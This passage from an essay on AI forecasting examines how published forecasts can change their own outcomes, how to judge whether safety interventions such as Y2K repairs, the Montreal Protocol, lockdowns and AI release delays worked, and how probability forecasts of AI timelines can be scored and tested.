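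Perdomo's method is of little use for a single event like the arrival of transformative AI, because it learns how people respond from many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, and its forecasts match the outcomes only on average. The forecaster would say "about 50%" every time, even though the true probability was always either 60% or 10%. Perdomo points out that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

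### Being accurate and being useful

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they deploy models that make predictions about people. A route-planning app that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there and makes the traffic heavier. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. They call a model stable if it is still the best fit to the data that result from using it. In the first example, 40% is stable because the outcomes after announcing it give the forecaster no reason to change it. They also worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Roughly, the data must not respond too strongly to the model, which is why the corrections settled in the first example but not with the uncertain trigger.

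Stability is a weak test of whether a forecast is good. In Merton's bank example, forecasts of survival and failure are both stable, because either comes true if everyone believes it. The depositors who predicted the collapse saw only evidence that they had been right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also observe that someone can get accurate predictions either by learning about the world or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Suppose the forecaster in the first example pays a fine equal to the square of her error, counting arrival as 1 and non-arrival as 0. Her average fine is 0.24 if she announces the accurate 40%. If she announces 42.5%, the extra alarm reduces the true probability to 38.75% and her average fine to just under 0.239. She does slightly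 better by exaggerating, because a slowdown makes the outcome more predictable. The gain is tiny here, but it shows that rewarding accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty when forecasters can influence the outcome.

### Why conditional forecasts mostly avoid the problem

The forecaster in these examples could have published her two conditional probabilities, 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. Her readers' reaction changes how likely a slowdown is but doesn't change either of those probabilities, so she doesn't need to guess how alarmed her readers will be. This is a good reason to prefer policy-conditional forecasts when the readers include the people who will decide the policy.

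Publishing a conditional forecast can still change whether it comes true if publication affects something other than whether the policy happens. A forecast of early arrival might attract investment, raising the probability of early arrival without a slowdown from 60% to 65%. It might also frighten governments into a stricter slowdown than the forecaster had in mind, or lead companies to rush their largest training runs before the rules take effect. The forecaster can account for strictness by specifying the policy in detail, but has to estimate the other effects.

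Publishing a forecast can also change when governments adopt a policy. In the earlier example of 2,000 futures, AI arrived early in 45% of those with a pause, because governments mostly paused when progress was fast. If a forecast persuaded them to pause at any speed of progress, that share would fall to 27.5%, even though pauses would work no better than before. A forecaster who had estimated the probability of early AI if governments paused regardless of the speed of progress would have said 27.5% and wouldn't need to revise it.

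### Ord's one in six

Estimates of catastrophic risk are often unconditional, so they depend on how people respond to the danger. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The largest risk he identified was from AI that doesn't share human values, which he put at about one in ten.

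These figures already assume a substantial response. Ord wrote that they "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and start taking the risks very seriously. If he had assumed that concern and spending would stay at their present levels, his estimates would have been substantially higher, but he thought they would have overstated the chance of a catastrophe. He compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected people to remove before pulling the trigger.

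Ord's choice is reasonable for someone who wants to say what will probably happen. The danger is that readers take one in six as the risk if they do nothing, and decide that they can live with it. To see how this could go wrong, suppose that the risk is one in three under business as usual, as two bullets would imply, and one in twelve with a serious response. If a serious response is two-thirds likely, the overall risk is one in six:

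1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/12 = 1/6

If the published figure reassures enough people to halve the chance of a serious response, the risk rises to one in four. Ord's estimate would then be too low, even if it was correct before people read it.

A business-as-usual figure has the opposite weakness. Readers may mistake it for a prediction and dismiss its author as an alarmist when people respond and the catastrophe doesn't happen. Ord's two bullets convey both numbers in one image, but "one in six" is easier to quote. *The Precipice* also warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, a wider margin than the difference between one bullet and two. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that readers may still anchor too strongly on the published figures. If other forecasters also anchor on them, their agreement with Ord will look like independent support.

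### Do AI forecasts speed up AI or slow it down?

Sarma and colleagues think forecasts that AI will arrive early may speed it up by attracting money and talent, and forecasts that it will arrive late may slow it down by discouraging investment. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The American chip industry's trade association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans. Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep to that pace would fall behind.

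Moore was well placed to judge, and the mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without the law. The comparison with AI is also loose, because engineers could use Moore's law to set targets for their next chip, while "AGI by 2027" includes no intermediate targets and doesn't define AGI. Forecasts of AGI are more likely to affect how much companies spend than to guide their research.

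A harsher version of the argument blames people who publish short timelines as a warning. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that they wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. In his view, by announcing that language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. Marcus thinks this may partly explain why the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was so aggressive towards Anthropic when it refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. He draws on an essay by Casey Mock, who wrote that the warnings made Hegseth want the technology more.

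Marcus offers little evidence that the warnings, rather than the products and the companies' own marketing, had these effects. Officials could have concluded from using AI that it was militarily valuable. Marcus also thinks the forecasts were badly wrong, so he is not claiming that they fulfilled themselves. He believes they made companies richer and governments greedier without bringing AGI close, and that people may ignore the next warning when AGI really is near. His charge still matters for anyone who publishes a short timeline as a warning, because an official who believes the date could just as easily race to build AGI as regulate it.

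Some forecasters openly hope for the second response. The AI Futures Project wants governments to prevent the rapid progress that it forecast in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. Lifland was replying to a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei also committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait.

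Lifland gave median estimates of how far such measures would delay two milestones, if companies applied them throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These forecasts are conditional on policy, so they wouldn't be wrong if a government adopted a waiting period because of them. They also show that the warnings can't have slowed AI development much so far. Even if the warnings were the only reason for Anthropic's experiment, which is unlikely, a 14-day wait at one company would barely change the chance of SAR in 2027. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

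This evidence doesn't show whether AI forecasts have, on balance, sped up AI or slowed it. It does suggest that a typical forecast has much less influence than the one in the worked example, where each extra percentage point in the forecast added a point to the chance of a slowdown. If it took ten extra points to add one, a forecaster whose honest unconditional estimate was 45% could publish 60%, and the true probability would fall by less than one percentage point. Most forecasters can therefore ignore their own influence, except when a government commissions the forecast, it reaches a very large audience, or it belongs to a set of forecasts that all move together.

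## How can anyone tell whether a safety intervention worked?

Suppose that a forecast of disaster frightens a government into acting, and the disaster never comes. The officials who acted will say that they prevented it, and whoever paid the bill may ask whether there was anything to prevent. At least four explanations fit what they have all seen:

- The danger was real and the intervention worked.
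- The danger was never real, or was much smaller than people thought.
- The disaster is still coming, but later than expected.
- The danger was real and the intervention useless, but everyone was lucky.

When preparation succeeds, people often conclude from the lack of damage that the danger was small and the preparation unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox. A town that builds a flood wall and stays dry may come to resent the cost of the wall. But the lack of damage doesn't prove that the preparation worked either. If no flood has come yet, a builder whose wall would collapse in the first one can still cite the dry town as proof of good work.

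To settle the argument, they would need to know the intervention effect, which is the difference between what happened with the wall and what would have happened without it, all else equal. Nobody can observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to find a substitute for it.

### What a non-event shows

Before a feared event is due, an analyst gives a 25% chance that the danger is real and the intervention effective, 25% that the danger is real and the intervention ineffective, and 50% that there is no danger. She also estimates the probability of no disaster in each case. If no disaster happens, she applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the two figures for each case and then scaling up the results so that they add to 100%.

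| Explanation | Before | Chance of no disaster | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, effective intervention | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 28% |
| Real danger, ineffective intervention | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 9% |
| No danger | 50% | 100% | 50% | 63% |

She now thinks there is a 75% chance that the intervention was effective if the danger was real, up from 50%. But she has learned almost nothing about whether it worked or was never needed, because "no danger" was twice as likely as "effective intervention" before and is 2.2 times as likely now.

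Even the 28% overstates the chance that the intervention prevented a disaster, because people facing a real danger had a 30% chance of escaping without effective help. An effective intervention raised that chance to 90%, so it prevented a disaster in only two-thirds of the cases where the danger was real, the intervention was effective and no disaster happened. The probability that it prevented a disaster is therefore two-thirds of 28%, or about 19%.

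A delayed disaster is just as hard to rule out. A quiet year is certain both if the danger isn't due until next decade and if there is no danger, so an analyst can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

She needs evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. Suppose that a neighbouring country faced the same danger, did nothing about it, and had its own separate 30% chance of being lucky:

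| Explanation | After no disaster at home | If the neighbour escapes too | If disaster strikes the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, effective intervention | 28% | 11% | 75% |
| Real danger, ineffective intervention | 9% | 4% | 25% |
| No danger | 63% | 85% | 0% |

She can learn far more from what happens to the neighbouring country than from her own country's quiet year. Real comparisons are rarely this clear, because the neighbour may not have faced the same danger, or may have benefited from her country's precautions.

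### Countries that did less about Y2K

Programmers once saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so a machine might read 2000 as 1900. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of a program that subtracts 50 from 00 and calculates that someone born in 1950 is −50 years old. Official warnings about this "Y2K" bug were conditional. President Clinton said in 1998 that the problem might cause only "a rash of annoyances" or might affect electric power "if not addressed". Governments and companies addressed it, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. That outcome is consistent with Clinton's warning but doesn't show that it was right.

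The repairs cost about $100 billion in the United States, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000). One journalist put the worldwide cost at $500 billion. The committee judged the American spending necessary. The economist John Quiggin, who had been a sceptic before the date, thought most of it was wasted. His main evidence, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), came from countries that had done much less to prepare.

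Italy was the best-known laggard. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. In November a quasi-official British group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet, like the neighbour in the example, Europe had evidently come through unharmed by the time midnight approached in New York. Unprepared small businesses and schools also had few problems when they reopened in January.

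The Senate committee, which admitted to being somewhat surprised, suggested four reasons why less-prepared countries did so well:

- Outsiders had poor information about how much those countries relied on computers and how ready they were.
- Many of them made repairs in the last two months of 1999, using methods that earlier starters had worked out.
- Multinational companies had fixed their own sites and pushed their host countries to prepare.
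- Extra staff and manual back-up systems coped better than expected.

If the middle two are right, other people's spending partly protected Italy, so its experience is poor evidence of what would have happened without repairs. Quiggin replied that this didn't fit the official account, in which somebody had to check huge numbers of individual devices. He added that if one country could rely on repairs made elsewhere, Australia could have done so too, instead of spending A$12 billion. His reply is convincing for lifts and microwave ovens, but weaker for software sold around the world, where one company's correction can protect customers who have never heard of the bug.

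Quiggin also argued that the outcome was predictable by mid-1999. Consultants at the Gartner Group had expected 35% of failures to occur during that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That inference is somewhat too strong, because if one critical failure had been expected in 1999 and two in 2000, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing none in 1999. The absence of reported critical failures in 1999 was good evidence against hundreds in 2000, but not against two.

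Engineers could test individual systems without a comparison country, by setting a test computer's clock forward and seeing what broke. A software engineer who commented on Quiggin's *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, recalled finding faults that would have affected laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin agreed that such systems needed fixing, but he objected to taking as much care over everything else, when most organisations could have waited for something to fail and then repaired it. Over 70% of American companies in surveys had Y2K glitches before the new year, and the public noticed almost none of them.

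The evidence suggests that repairs probably prevented serious failures in a small number of critical systems, but that much of the remaining work prevented little. A proper evaluation could have quantified both effects, but almost nobody attempted one. Quiggin thought incentives explained much of this. Managers who argued for waiting risked blame if anything broke, whereas arguing for checking everything let them credit their own thoroughness if the new year passed without problems.

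### Modelling a world without the ozone treaty

In 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy ozone, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet (UV) light. All countries share one atmosphere, so no country can serve as a comparison, and researchers have had to use computers to simulate what would have happened without the treaty.

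Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting gases and their production grew by 3% a year. Simulated ozone fell to 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Actual ozone at middle latitudes was only 4–5% below its 1964–1980 average in 2018–2020, according to Bernhard, Bais and colleagues (2023), in *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*.

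A simulation of the world without an intervention is evidence only if there is some reason to trust the simulation. McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019), in *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, checked two such models against instruments on the ground. The models implied that, without the treaty, sunburning UV at middle latitudes would have become about 20% stronger between the early 1990s and the late 2010s. At clean-air sites, the measured daily peaks stayed essentially constant for about 20 years. One model put ozone about 8% too high on average across the latitudes where most people live, but the models reproduced the main geographical and seasonal patterns, and laboratory experiments support the chemistry behind them.

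Ozone is also an easier case to judge because the danger had begun to appear before the intervention. Scientists had observed a hole over Antarctica, so it was hard to claim that the danger was never real. The damage then began to reverse as ozone-depleting gases declined. Bernhard and colleagues report that September ozone over Antarctica has risen by 12% per decade since 2000, although October ozone shows no clear recovery yet.

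The least certain part of the calculation is how much of these gases people would have produced without the treaty. Emissions grew by roughly 4% a year in the 1970s and 1980s, so McKenzie and colleagues call an assumption of 3% modest. But some countries might have banned the gases on their own, and manufacturers might have found cheaper substitutes. The models show what continued growth in production would have done, so crediting the treaty with all of the difference assumes that production would have kept growing without it.

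Behaviour matters even more when researchers estimate the effects on health. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* cites a US government estimate that the treaty will prevent 11 million cases of melanoma in the United States among people born between 1890 and 2100. The estimate assumes that people wouldn't have changed how much time they spent in the sun. If UV had doubled or quadrupled, many would surely have stayed indoors or covered up, so the treaty would have prevented fewer cancers than estimated but spared people a great deal of inconvenience.

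### Estimates of deaths averted by lockdowns

That assumption matters most in the debate over COVID-19 lockdowns. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated that lockdowns, school closures and similar measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) in 11 countries by 4 May 2020.

"Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe" used recorded deaths to estimate the reproduction number, which is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. This number started at about 3.8 and fell by 82%, to an average of 0.66. The paper estimated that 3.1 million more people would have died if it had stayed at its starting level. The 11 countries studied had about 375 million inhabitants, so if the virus killed 1% of those who caught it, that many extra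 deaths would have required more than four-fifths of the population to catch it by about mid-April. It is hard to imagine everyone else carrying on as normal while that many people fell ill.

Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that their no-intervention figures were "illustrative only" because people would have changed their behaviour without government orders. They also noted an error in the other direction, because more patients would have died in overwhelmed hospitals. Public claims based on the research left out these qualifications. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman said it was clear that the measures "have saved about 3.1 million lives". According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state later used the research in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 people.

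Critics questioned the method as well as the counterfactual:

- The reproduction number could change only on the day a new measure began, so any earlier or more gradual change in behaviour had to show up as the effect of some measure. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* reconstructed infections without this restriction, and reached the apparently contradictory result that they were already falling before Britain's full lockdown.
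- Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary on the research, objected that the reproduction number falls anyway as the virus runs out of people to infect. This is true but can't explain much of the 82%. By Flaxman's estimate at most 4% of people had caught the virus, which would lower the number by only about 4% if everyone mixed equally.
- People don't mix equally, and an epidemic that quickly infects the best-connected people slows down sooner. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, which argues against lockdowns, cites a reanalysis that allowed for such differences. It put the deaths averted at about 132,000, less than a twentieth of the original figure.

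Comparing places that acted differently should help, as it did with Y2K. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tried three methods on American data and found that those that didn't compare places with and without a measure tended to overstate its effect, because people had also become more careful voluntarily. But governments usually impose measures when cases are rising, as *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* points out, so even a good comparison has to separate the effects of a lockdown from other changes that follow it.

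The two published totals, 3.1 million and 132,000, are estimates that differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how the epidemic would have gone without lockdowns. The ozone researchers also had to estimate what would have happened without intervention, but chlorine destroys ozone however people react to it. The spread of a virus depends on people's behaviour, which can change in response to the news even without a lockdown.

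### Lowering a risk and finding that it was always lower

An estimate of risk can fall because someone made the world safer, or because people learned that it was already safer than they had feared. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord illustrated the difference with two pieces of good news about climate change.

The first concerns emissions. Many of the direst predictions assumed the worst of four standard paths for greenhouse gases, and the world is now heading somewhere between the lowest two. Ord credits this partly to human action. The second concerns how much the planet would warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. For 40 years scientists could say only that the warming would probably be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of something higher. The UN's climate panel has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, and gives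 a 95% chance that the warming would be below 5°C. The range narrowed because scientists learned more about the climate's sensitivity, not because anyone had changed it.

Even in the emissions example, judging whether policy worked requires a counterfactual. Ord describes the four paths as somewhat arbitrary choices meant to cover a broad range of possibilities. The worst path was not an estimate of what would happen without climate policy, so the gap between it and the present path doesn't measure what policy achieved.

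If an intervention lowered a risk, abandoning it may bring the risk back, as would happen if countries began making CFCs again, but if the risk was always low, countries can stop paying for protection. The chips embedded in machinery are a clear example of a Y2K risk that was always low. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had reduced the projected rate to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Repairs can't explain the drop, because replacing faulty chips usually meant scrapping the machines that contained them.

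AI risk can also change because developers switch to a different kind of AI. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to win, with no information about human values. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text about human values and don't have to be built as agents, though people can turn them into agents. Ord thought this shift had mixed effects on risk. Someone comparing the danger before and after a safety policy of the early 2020s could easily credit the policy with a change that came from the technology.

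### GPT-2 and the 2023 pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, warning that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. This was a conditional claim about what could happen if OpenAI released the full model to everyone at once, and OpenAI gave no probability. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

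The quiet months before November fit all four explanations. The months afterwards are more useful because the delay had ended and anyone could download the model. If the delay had been preventing a large amount of machine-written propaganda, that propaganda should then have appeared. No such surge from GPT-2 became apparent, which suggests that the model was never very dangerous. In Ord's terms, OpenAI mostly discovered that the risk was low and did little to reduce it. The delay may still have given other people time to prepare, and the result is weak evidence about more capable models.

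A company can delay a product as a precaution without predicting that it will cause harm. If the company estimates a 10% chance of serious harm, and its estimate is right, nine such delays in ten will turn out to have been unnecessary. Critics of AI safety often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, but to show that OpenAI was wrong to wait nine months, they would have to argue that the chance of harm was too small to justify the delay, given what the company knew in February 2019.

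The pause letter of March 2023 is a different case because the intervention never happened. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of risks if development continued unchecked, but gave no probability or date for a catastrophe. The leading companies carried on, and OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 followed incidents of its own. More than three years after the letter, AI systems are far more powerful, and there has been no catastrophe on the scale the signatories feared.

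For once, the world without the intervention is the one that everybody can see, and the world with the pause is missing. What its survival shows depends on how much risk a signatory had in mind. Consider an observer who was undecided in 2023 between no danger and some particular chance of catastrophe by now:

| Chance of catastrophe by now, if the danger was real | Belief in the danger before | Belief in the danger now |
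|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

Anyone who was nearly certain of disaster by 2026 should have changed their mind. But the letter didn't claim that disaster was nearly certain, and someone who signed it because of a 5% risk has learned almost nothing from the outcome. Signatories also can't say that events have proved them right, because a letter that gave no probability is about as hard to confirm as to refute.

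It is also hard to tell whether the letter reduced the risk in some other way. Within about seven months, the American and British governments had both taken up the safety of advanced AI, and 28 countries had signed a declaration on it. Ord calls this an amazing shift. But ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, GPT-4 came out the same month as the letter, and two founders of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, gave their own warnings in May. No country experienced these events without the letter, so there is no comparison that would separate its effect from theirs.

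### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. Anthropic feared that if everyone got such a model at once, attackers would use it faster than defenders could respond.

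Public counts of software flaws would be a poor test of whether the intervention worked. Suppose people record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit only 1% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000, even though the percentage stays the same.

Such counts also wouldn't show what an unrestricted release would have done. More known flaws could mean more danger, or could mean that defenders were finding old flaws before attackers did. A better test would be what defenders did with their head start. For example, if they reported 5,000 flaws to the software's maintainers and the maintainers fixed 200, only 4% of the reported flaws would be gone.

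In that case, if attackers exploited few of the 5,000, repairs couldn't be the main reason. Keeping the details secret might have helped, or attackers might have lacked tools as good as Mythos Preview, and the danger would only be delayed until they had them. Researchers could learn more by comparing how often attackers broke into software whose maintainers had early access and similar software whose maintainers didn't. They would have to allow for Anthropic having chosen important software, which attackers would be likely to target too.

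### Emergency fixes and decoy servers

Unpatched machines that attackers could reach would provide better evidence of whether a safety intervention worked. Suppose the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, release emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Word has leaked early, and many people fear that attackers with AI will break into websites before the owners can install the fixes.

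Five days later, nobody has reported mass attacks, but attackers have broken into a few decoy servers that a researcher deliberately left vulnerable.

The decoys serve as a comparison, like the neighbouring country in the earlier example. They faced the same attackers without the fix and were broken into, which all but rules out the possibility that the flaws were harmless or that nobody was trying to use them. But a few decoys are little evidence of how widely attackers were searching, so they don't show how many ordinary websites would have been broken into without the fix. Five days is also a short time, when some owners take months to install updates.

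A survey of ordinary websites would help answer this. If attackers later broke into 20% of sites without the fix and 1% of similar sites with it, the fix would be the main reason more sites weren't breached. If they broke into about 1% of each, the attackers were probably less active than people had feared, and that would explain the lack of mass attacks better than the fix would. Site owners who update quickly tend to be careful in other ways too, so the survey should compare sites whose security is otherwise similar.

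### US chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Ord describes the aim as keeping the best chips out of China and delaying the growth of its chip industry. The policy therefore rested on a conditional prediction about timing, that Chinese AI would advance more slowly with the controls than without them.

Four years later, the best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones. Supporters of the controls can say they kept China behind, critics can say China nearly caught up despite them, and both could be right. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. Chinese companies might have drawn level, or they might have put less effort into making do with fewer chips.

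The policy also had a large loophole, because Chinese companies could rent the restricted chips in data centres abroad. The first four years were therefore a test of partial controls. A new rule restricting such rentals would be a test of stricter ones.

A Chinese developer might predict, for example, that the time between its major releases would double if it lost this access entirely. This would be a policy-conditional forecast, and a company that the rule would hurt has a reason to exaggerate. But the forecast would include a number, so people could check it if the company did lose access.

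A slower schedule at that one company wouldn't be enough to show that the new rule worked, because other changes, such as American efforts to stop distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one), could slow Chinese companies down at the same time. A fairer test would compare Chinese companies that relied on rented foreign chips with those that didn't, since a crackdown on distillation should affect both. If the typical gap between releases grew from 6 months to 12 in the first group and from 6 to 8 in the second, we would estimate that two of the first group's six extra months would have happened anyway and that the rule caused the other four.

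## How can a probability about AI timelines be tested?

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Neither outcome would prove her wrong. If it doesn't arrive, she can say she thought it would probably come later, and if it does, she can say she thought the chances were nearly even. But either outcome can support her forecast over one that gave a different probability, and a long record of forecasts can show whether her probabilities deserve trust.

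### Scoring one outcome

A scoring rule converts a probability and an outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better. Forecasters mostly use two. In both, p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event:

- The Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
- The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe, provided their forecasts don't influence the outcome. Someone who believes 60% expects a Brier score of 0.24 if she reports 60%, and 0.40 if she reports 100%. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between p and the outcome, she would expect 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

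Suppose one forecaster gave transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gave it 10%, and neither forecast was conditional on any policy.

| | She gave 60% | He gave 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if AI arrives | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic score if AI arrives | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't | 0.92 | 0.11 |

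If one forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date and another gives it 60%, either outcome is evidence for one forecast over the other. Non-arrival favours the first forecast by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1, and arrival favours the second by 60 to 10, or 6 to 1. An observer who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts would end up 69% confident in the first after non-arrival, or 86% confident in the second after arrival. Neither result is strong enough to refute the other forecast.

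A record of many forecasts can provide stronger evidence about which of two forecasters is more accurate than a single outcome can. If one forecaster had given each of ten unrelated events a 60% chance and another had given each a 10% chance, and six of the events happened, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by about 1,800 to 1. If only one happened, it would favour the second by about 250 to 1.

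With enough forecasts, an observer can also check calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives 60% happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gave 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who gave 90% to half of them and 10% to the rest has a better score, 0.09. The second forecaster has better resolution, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that don't.

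### Why a date can recede without a mistake

Transformative AI can arrive only once, so people look for other signs that a forecaster is unreliable. One popular sign is a predicted date that keeps moving later. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes "Platt's Law", named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years ahead. A date 30 years away is soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired by the time anyone can check it.

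A date can recede without any error, though. Suppose that if AI hasn't arrived yet, it always has a 5% chance of arriving in the next year. The median wait is:

ln(0.5) / ln(0.95) ≈ 13.5 years

A forecaster might believe that the median time until AI arrives will stay at 13.5 years until it does. Her median date would be the middle of 2040 at the start of 2027 and, if AI hadn't arrived, the middle of 2041 a year later. She should postpone the date by a year for every year that passes without AI, and each of her forecasts could be right.

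Most forecasters think the yearly chance will change, so their dates move more slowly as time passes. The forecaster who used a lognormal distribution in April 2025 had a median of April 2029. If AI hasn't arrived by April 2027 and she has learned nothing else, her median should be February 2030, ten months later.

### The drift test

A forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise her probability for a fixed date. If she expects to raise it next year, she already has a reason to raise it now. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities that she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one:

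P(today) = E[P(tomorrow)]

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. At the start of 2027, her probability that it arrives by the end of 2040 is 51.2%. A year later, there is a 5% chance that AI has arrived, which raises her probability to 100%, and a 95% chance that it hasn't, which lowers it to 48.7%. The average, weighted by these chances, is still 51.2%. Her probability should therefore fall by a couple of points a year as long as AI hasn't arrived, and the small chance of a jump to 100% offsets this decline.

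If a forecast keeps drifting in one direction by more than expected, that is evidence of bias. A single large revision isn't, because anyone can be surprised once. But a forecaster who has had to shorten her timeline several times in a row should have started to allow for this pattern in her forecasts.

Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved earlier four times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, although the passage of time alone would have moved it slightly later. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance of four moves earlier would be 1 in 16. This suggests the drift was more than chance, but people tend to run this test on forecasters whose drift they have already noticed. His median then moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

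Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have shifted more in one big jump than in a steady drift. The first two columns of dates below come from Alexander and Sarma and colleagues, and the last comes from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey.

| Median date for | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

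Sarma and colleagues consider the move to earlier dates a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computing models. But the people using these methods all saw ChatGPT at the same time, so one surprise could explain much of the agreement.

The surveys' milestone forecasts show clearer problems. Respondents in 2016 and 2022 gave dates for the same 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The typical date moved three years later between the surveys, which Alexander describes as halfway between a fixed date and Platt's Law. By his count in 2023, the 2016 group had placed six milestones too early and six too late, while the 2022 group had placed nine too late and none too early. Some of the 2022 group's forecasts were for milestones AI had already reached. For example, their median date for winning at top-level poker was 2027,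 but an AI had done it in 2019. Three months after the 2022 survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. If people always say "about six years" for problems of medium difficulty, those who happen to say it six years before the solution will look prescient.

### Forecasts that were too slow

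Forecasters can build a long track record on questions that resolve within a year or two, which they can't do on transformative AI. Most groups have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters in a mid-2021 contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt underestimated future scores on two hard tests, MATH and MMLU. Forecasters in his follow-up contest for 2023 underestimated progress again, even though they had seen the first result.

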